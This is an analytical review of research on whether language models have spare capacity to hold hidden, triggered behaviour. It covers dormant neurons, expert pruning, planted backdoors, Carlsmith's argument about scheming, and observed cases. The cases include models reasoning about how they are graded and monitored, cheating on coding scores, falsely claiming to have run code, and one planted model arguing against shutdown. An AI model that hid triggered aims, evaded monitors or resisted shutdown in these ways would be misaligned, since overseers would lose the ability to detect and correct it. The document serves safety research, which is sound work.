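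Research published in October and November 2026 questions how much superposition trained networks contain. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers misread the best-known examples. Cammarata retrained an old image classifier at sizes spanning a 300-fold range. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, not several unrelated ones. For example, one neuron might respond to all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% have one main job and 7% have two related ones. The remaining 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

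If Cammarata is right, a larger network's extra neurons are still in use, because they make finer distinctions. Under superposition, a hidden behaviour would add a little noise to many unrelated features. In Cammarata's picture, it might instead take over a neuron for one kind of car, and the network would lose that distinction but keep the general concept. A test that only checks whether a photograph shows a car would miss the loss. However, a neuron can have a recognisable job without being necessary, so the 90% is not an estimate of how many neurons the model needs.

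In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Earlier researchers would have seen two unrelated uses, but the neuron contributes the same thing in both.

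They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so removing a single neuron may do no harm even when it helps recall the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared fine-tuned models, including some with planted backdoors, with the originals. Fine-tuning reused functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. This is further evidence that backdoors added by training tend to form in neurons that already do related work, even if a few dormant neurons could hold one.

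None of these findings excludes unused directions, which can exist even if every neuron has a single clear job.

### Silent on one token, busy on the next

A neuron can also be inactive on most tokens without being idle. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that an average of 92.7% of activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a current model whose neurons do output exact zeros. If a layer of 1,000 neurons used 73 on each token, about 14 kinds of token with separate sets of neurons would use the whole layer.

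*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports a similar test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose neurons are gated. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the model's main groups of neurons on each pass raised the loss, a measure of how far off the model's predictions are, by only 2.9%. The removed set was different on each pass, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons could be permanently deleted.

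*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a November 2026 post by inneratom-ai, applies the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needs on each token falls with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. Between these two models, the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, and the number not needed rises from about 23,000 to about a million. Whether a hidden behaviour could use the neurons not needed on a given token depends on whether it can avoid interfering on the tokens where they are needed.

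### What compression removes

Engineers regularly shrink language models with little loss, but compression can work by removing duplicates or unneeded precision, so this doesn't show that much of a model is idle. When Singh and Sajjad stored models' weights in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16, accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points in most cases, though one model lost 17 points on a test of film reviews. The share of dead neurons hardly changed. This kind of compression uses small amounts of spare precision across all the weights, and it can work even if no neuron is idle.

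Many of the 2026 pruning results concern mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. The router normally sends very few tokens to some experts. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) notes that developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, yet use remains highly uneven, which makes it possible to prune experts. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, that experts may be candidates for removal if they are rarely selected or contribute little.

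How much removing experts harms performance depends on the model. *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far* (2026) tested removing a quarter of the experts, from 32 to 24 per layer in gpt-oss-20b and from 8 to 6 in Mixtral. Perplexity rose in Mixtral, as it normally does after pruning, but not in gpt-oss-20b. The experts removed from gpt-oss-20b were evidently dispensable, but they may still have been in use. According to the paper, training spread the tokens too widely among experts, which would leave several experts doing similar work.

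Simple pruning methods give each expert a fixed score and remove the lowest-scoring ones, which can't distinguish an idle expert from a redundant one. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) therefore chooses the experts to keep jointly, so that the value of each depends on which others remain. It then adjusts the weights of the remaining experts to make up for the missing ones, which would be unnecessary if the removed experts had all been idle.

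Whole experts are also a crude unit for measuring idleness. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) describes a method that selects individual neurons inside the experts of six models. When the method kept half of the neurons, they were spread across many experts. Between 36% and 94% of the experts, depending on the model and the version of the method, kept between 10% and 90% of their neurons. Dewulf and colleagues, however, found no dead neurons in the experts of Laguna-XS.2, the model with so many in its first layer.

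The neurons in a rarely used expert, unlike dead neurons, may respond strongly to any token they receive, but the router seldom sends them one. The expert could therefore contain a complete, working ability that ordinary text rarely uses. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning* gives extra weight to the tokens that reach such experts, because the text sample used for pruning may contain too few examples of their specialised work. Zeng, Severi and colleagues cite BadMoE, a 2025 attack that placed backdoors in rarely used experts, so these too can hold a behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

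## Is there free room for a hidden policy?

A rarely used expert or a few near-idle neurons can hold a triggered behaviour. The argument that a whole latent policy could also fit, and at no cost, has five steps:

1. A trained network has room that its main task does not use.
2. A conditional behaviour can fit there without lowering performance on clean inputs.
3. The behaviour can borrow abilities that the network already has, so only a small part of it is new.
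4. Ordinary training does not remove it.
5. A latent policy therefore need not cost anything that training would select against.

Backdoor experiments support steps 1 to 3 fairly well and step 4 under some conditions. Step 5 also depends on how much computation reasoning takes while the model runs, which those experiments hardly measure.

### Competition for the unused room

Researchers have removed or silenced neurons without much harm, which is good evidence for step 1. But Dewulf and colleagues' modified training method led to better predictions, which suggests that useful features compete for the same spare capacity. A latent policy in an idle neuron may therefore take the place of a useful feature.

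A hidden policy would probably reduce a model's performance very little. Suppose the policy took up a million of the model's 8 billion parameters, and doubling the model's size would cut its prediction error by 5%. Losing 0.0125% of the parameters to the policy would then raise the error by about 0.001%, which no benchmark would detect.

A useful feature could still displace the policy, even if the policy caused only a tiny loss. Gradient descent strengthens a useful feature on every example where the feature reduces the error, while a policy that never acts during training gets no corrections that would preserve it. An exactly silent neuron would be safe from this, but the gated neurons of most current language models are rarely exactly silent. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith adds that parameters and computation may be scarcer early in training, when the model has formed fewer useful structures,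 so any extra load would matter more then.

Measured losses on clean inputs are also small. Zeng, Niu and colleagues' backdoored models lost about a point of accuracy or less on average. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) trained conditional behaviours into language models for useful purposes, such as controlling access or changing the style of answers. The behaviours activated on an average of 97% of triggered inputs, and scores on general benchmarks changed only marginally. A model could still lose a rare skill without much change in its benchmark average.

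The clearest support for step 3 comes from Gaperon, where three Latin words make the model switch to French, which it already knew. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, makes a similar argument about a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later. Any capable model needs an understanding of the world and some way of planning, so this model would differ from a well-intentioned one mainly in its goal. Gradient descent would only have to make the goal a long-term one, and the model would pursue it using the planning ability it already had.

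Carlsmith is less sure, because a network may have a tangle of habits and rules of thumb that all suit its current task, rather than a goal stored in one separate place. Redirecting these habits and rules towards a long-term goal would take many more changes, and the latent policy would need more capacity of its own.

### Does ordinary training clear it out?

The best-known evidence for step 4 is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave on a trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviours could persist through fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, which searches for bad behaviour and trains against it. In some cases, adversarial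 training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better.

As with the image classifiers, clean examples provide little training signal to change the triggered behaviour, but a backdoor's survival also depends on the training method. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It attributes the survival of backdoors to added weights that are too weak and poorly aligned with the parts of the model that respond to triggers. A modified method with stronger, better-aligned updates lowered attack success rates and preserved accuracy on clean inputs.

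Even a neuron that gets no corrections can change over a long training run, because many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the data. If the fraction is one in 100,000, a silent neuron's weights lose about 1% of their size in 1,000 steps of fine-tuning and about 63% in 100,000 steps. A behaviour that no training input activates could therefore survive brief safety training but fade during a much longer run. Gaperon's backdoors didn't have to last that long without reinforcement, because the poisoned documents were scattered throughout pretraining.

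Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe a similar effect on hidden aims. A model that conceals an aim may only ever need to earn reward in training, where reward is the score that reinforcement learning tries to increase. Its other tendencies then go unused and may degrade. Removing the circuitry for situations that never arise in training would make the network simpler, so even a slight bias toward simplicity would favor removing it.

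### Storage, arithmetic and serial reasoning

A hidden policy could use up some of a network's parameters, arithmetic or reasoning steps. The evidence about dormant neurons, unused directions and redundancy concerns the parameters.

In a dense network of fixed size, a layer of 12,000 neurons with 4,096 inputs each performs about 49 million multiplications per token, whether a given neuron affects the output or does nothing. Training can't make such a network faster by removing a latent policy. Hubinger therefore describes speed in machine learning as traditionally a hard cap, since the size of a model determines how long it can run.

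Reasoning is different because each step needs the result of the one before. Idle neurons in layer 10 can work alongside the busy ones in that layer, but they can't use a result that layer 11 has yet to compute. A long chain of reasoning needs a deeper network, which spare neurons in existing layers don't provide. The share of idle neurons in a layer, whether 1% or even 70%, is therefore weak evidence about whether the network has room for extra sequential steps.

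Models can get around this limit with chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate steps as tokens and reading them back. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a theoretical result that some tasks are exponentially hard for a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) but become exponentially easier once the model writes out the steps.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) measured how many planning steps models could learn to do in one forward pass. The models had to find paths through graphs, and the only training signal was whether the final answer was right. Very small models trained from scratch learned strategies of up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few worked examples in the prompt. A strategy learned at five steps or fewer still worked on problems that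 needed up to eight, so the models could carry out longer plans than they could discover.

These numbers come from one kind of puzzle, and other training methods may raise them. But if a similar limit applies to latent policies, a model following one that needed a dozen dependent planning steps would have to write some of them down, where a monitor might read them. This would use more tokens and make the policy easier to catch, however many spare neurons the model had.

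### The speed argument

Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. When he compares finished models, the main argument he finds against expecting schemers is that they need extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that doing well in training serves its aims. It also has to keep checking whether the time has come to act, despite people's attempts to trick it into revealing itself. If it sabotages its work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught.

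He estimates the smallest of these computational burdens for an imagined network of 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 serial steps per input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, and the model can't start working towards reward until it has decided, the decision uses about 0.1% of the network's computation. He estimates that a schemer could save at most about 0.0001% of its parameters by having a simpler goal. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the savings from the simpler goal.

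The 0.1% figure depends on the network's depth. At the same ten steps per layer, the decision would use about 0.8% of the steps in a 120-layer model and about 3% in a 32-layer model like Gaperon 8B. These are shares of the available depth. The model does the same amount of arithmetic with or without the decision, so it loses something only if the decision delays work the main task needed to do in those layers.

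Whether there is a delay depends on how the latent policy is connected to ordinary behaviour. Carlsmith's schemer does well in training because it has concluded that doing well will benefit it, so it has to reach that conclusion before it can behave well. A backdoored model does its main task by default, and the trigger only overrides the result. The model can check for the trigger while it does the main task, and if the check uses idle neurons, it might cause no delay. Carlsmith's 0.1% estimate would therefore largely not apply to a latent policy built like a backdoor. It applies best to a model whose good behaviour is itself part of its plan.

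Carlsmith acknowledges that some of the reasoning could run in parallel, and that a model could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of repeating the reasoning every time. The model would then need less reasoning and more storage, of which there seems to be plenty. But once the stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training could keep it and remove the aims that first led to it.

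Hubinger agrees that a deceptive model has to do more computation, which he thinks offers some real hope. He argues that it doesn't need more weights, because each time it runs, the model works out what training rewards, and the answer exists only in its activations. But he doubts that developers could use speed to prevent deception, since they build bigger models because more computation improves performance. In one set of translation models, the smallest model that fitted its training data well did worst on new data. He concludes that models selected strongly for speed would be uncompetitive. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a forum post, disputes how strongly speed is disfavoured in practice.

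The other reply is that scheming may need too little extra computation or too few extra parameters for training to select against it. Carlsmith thinks differences of 0.1% of computation or 0.0001% of parameters could easily be lost in the noise from other choices, such as when to stop training or how much written reasoning to allow a model. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a schemer could use the same quick rules of thumb as any other model for routine work and reason about its aims only when it needs to.

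Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that the pressure for speed is weak. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the reasoning that o3 wrote out at different points in its training, before any safety training. As training went on, o3 reasoned more about how its answers would be graded or monitored. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which it remarked that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one test, where the model could falsify a log, reasoning about grading and oversight became steadily more common while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

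Training didn't remove this reasoning to save tokens. But thinking about how a task is graded may earn a model more reward, which may have made up for the extra tokens. Thinking about an aim that never affects training earns no extra reward, so the result is weaker evidence that this kind of reasoning would survive.

Later safety training reduced reasoning about grading and oversight in the log test from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. In an impossible coding task it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, and in a test of deliberate underperformance it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the log test stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down. If it only stopped writing it down, the reasoning now takes up layers of the network instead of written text, and Xu's limit of a few steps would apply.

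The Chinese model GLM-5.3 has shown something closer to the first kind of reasoning on Carlsmith's list. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that it occasionally considers how its actions might change it through training, even in tasks that don't mention training. They guess that this grew out of reasoning about grading and reward during reinforcement learning. In these examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, so it was not scheming. Still, the reasoning that counts as a burden in the speed argument can arise in ordinary training and survive it.

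### From a trigger to a judgement

Most behaviours in backdoor experiments, such as a short fixed output or a switch to French, are much simpler than a policy. Recent experiments come a little closer, because the trigger is the meaning of the input and the response is a general tendency.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to misbehave only when the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) indicated, in varying words, that nobody would review the answers. One copy ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, one left out obvious dangers, one left tasks unfinished, one argued against being shut down and one recommended harmful quick fixes. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose hidden behaviour couldn't distinguish the five models from their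 controls, which had no hidden behaviour.

Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each pair on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, without the special system prompt, and updated only 5% of the parameters. Afterwards, all five models with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than their controls. In four of them, it became about as strong as it did when the researchers updated every parameter. The tendency was apparently already in the weights, and a small change was enough to make it appear without its condition. This supports step 3, but it doesn't show how much the hidden behaviour reduced performance on the main task or which neurons held it.

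| Case | What switches the behaviour on | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft study | a fixed trigger | produces a short fixed output |
| Gaperon | three Latin words | continues in French or German |
| Kane and colleagues | a statement, in varying words, that nobody reviews the answers | shows a general tendency, such as ignoring dangers |
| Latent policy with a hidden aim | a judgement that acting now would succeed | makes a plan and carries it out |

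*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports where a conditional tendency sits in a network. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs, even though the outputs don't openly show it. Here the teachers either agreed or disagreed with the user's claims regardless of the truth. In two families of models, the body of the student (everything below its output layer) carried far more of the trait (0.55 to 0.73 on the paper's scale) than the output layer did (0.04 to 0.21), so an audit of the output layer would miss most of it. A constant push from "yes" towards "no" could make a model disagree with every claim, so this trait needs much less capacity than planning does.

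Planning would be the most computationally demanding part of a real latent policy, but it would run only when the policy acts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens per answer, uses 10 of them to check whether to act, and writes a 5,000-token plan once in a million answers. The checks take up 1% of its tokens, while the plans average 0.005 tokens per answer. Almost all of the computation that training could select against is therefore in the checks. A policy might need far more reasoning than a backdoor when it acts, but the difference would have little effect on training.

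Checking for a fixed trigger takes almost no extra computation. Gaperon 8B recognises its Latin trigger phrase in its early layers, without writing extra tokens. Judging whether anyone is watching, or whether a plan would work, could take several steps on every input, each depending on the one before. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for a model only somewhat more capable than people, especially if they monitor it and set traps. The model would have to check often enough to avoid being caught without taking too much attention away from its task. It could instead wait for an unmistakable signal, which would take as little computation to check for as a trigger, but he notes that such an obvious opportunity may never come.

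Dormant-neuron experiments are good evidence that a hidden policy would need little capacity if it had a simple condition and a response the model already knows. They are weaker evidence for policies that require more careful judgement. None of the experiments described here planted a policy that has to weigh its chances of success and then compared the model's reasoning and performance with those of a matched clean model.

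### Would training produce one?

Researchers or attackers deliberately planted the backdoors in these experiments, mostly by training the network on poisoned examples that linked the trigger to the response. An accidental latent policy would form without such examples. The experiments show that networks can contain hidden behaviours, but not that ordinary training would produce them.

Some conditional behaviours arise without a planted trigger. A large search found prompts that led Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues tested this difference by fine-tuning 5% of a set of added LoRA weights on examples of each behaviour, then dividing the resulting score by the score from training all of the added weights. The ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours.

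They found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 27B, which can express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of the added weights brought out this behavior almost fully, while teaching the model to answer in Greek or mention birds in nearly every sentence took at least 25%. Mallen and Shlegeris also describe an Anthropic model that exploits flaws in the scoring of coding tasks but behaves well in chat, so the coding context works like a trigger even though nobody planted it.

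These conditional behaviours arise naturally, but none requires a hidden aim. Ordinary training could lead a model to claim falsely that it ran code, because the training text contains many reports of code that did run. The model that cheats on code was rewarded for cheating. Training data or rewards could have directly supported both behaviours in the contexts where they appear. Training gives no such support to a policy that acts only in situations that don't occur in training.

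Carlsmith considers a different reason why a policy like this might arise, which he calls the counting argument. A model with almost any long-term aim could do well in training to further that aim, whereas only a few goals would lead a model to do well for other reasons, so more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers. He gives a loose version of this argument some weight, but he warns that counting possible models ignores what training selects for, just as counting the ways to arrange car parts ignores the fact that factories build working cars.

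How much this count matters depends on how much a latent policy lowers reward. If the extra reasoning lowers reward noticeably, training can favour the other models even if there are fewer of them. If the reduction is too small to distinguish from noise, differences in reward don't favour either kind, and the outcome depends on which kind training was more likely to reach.
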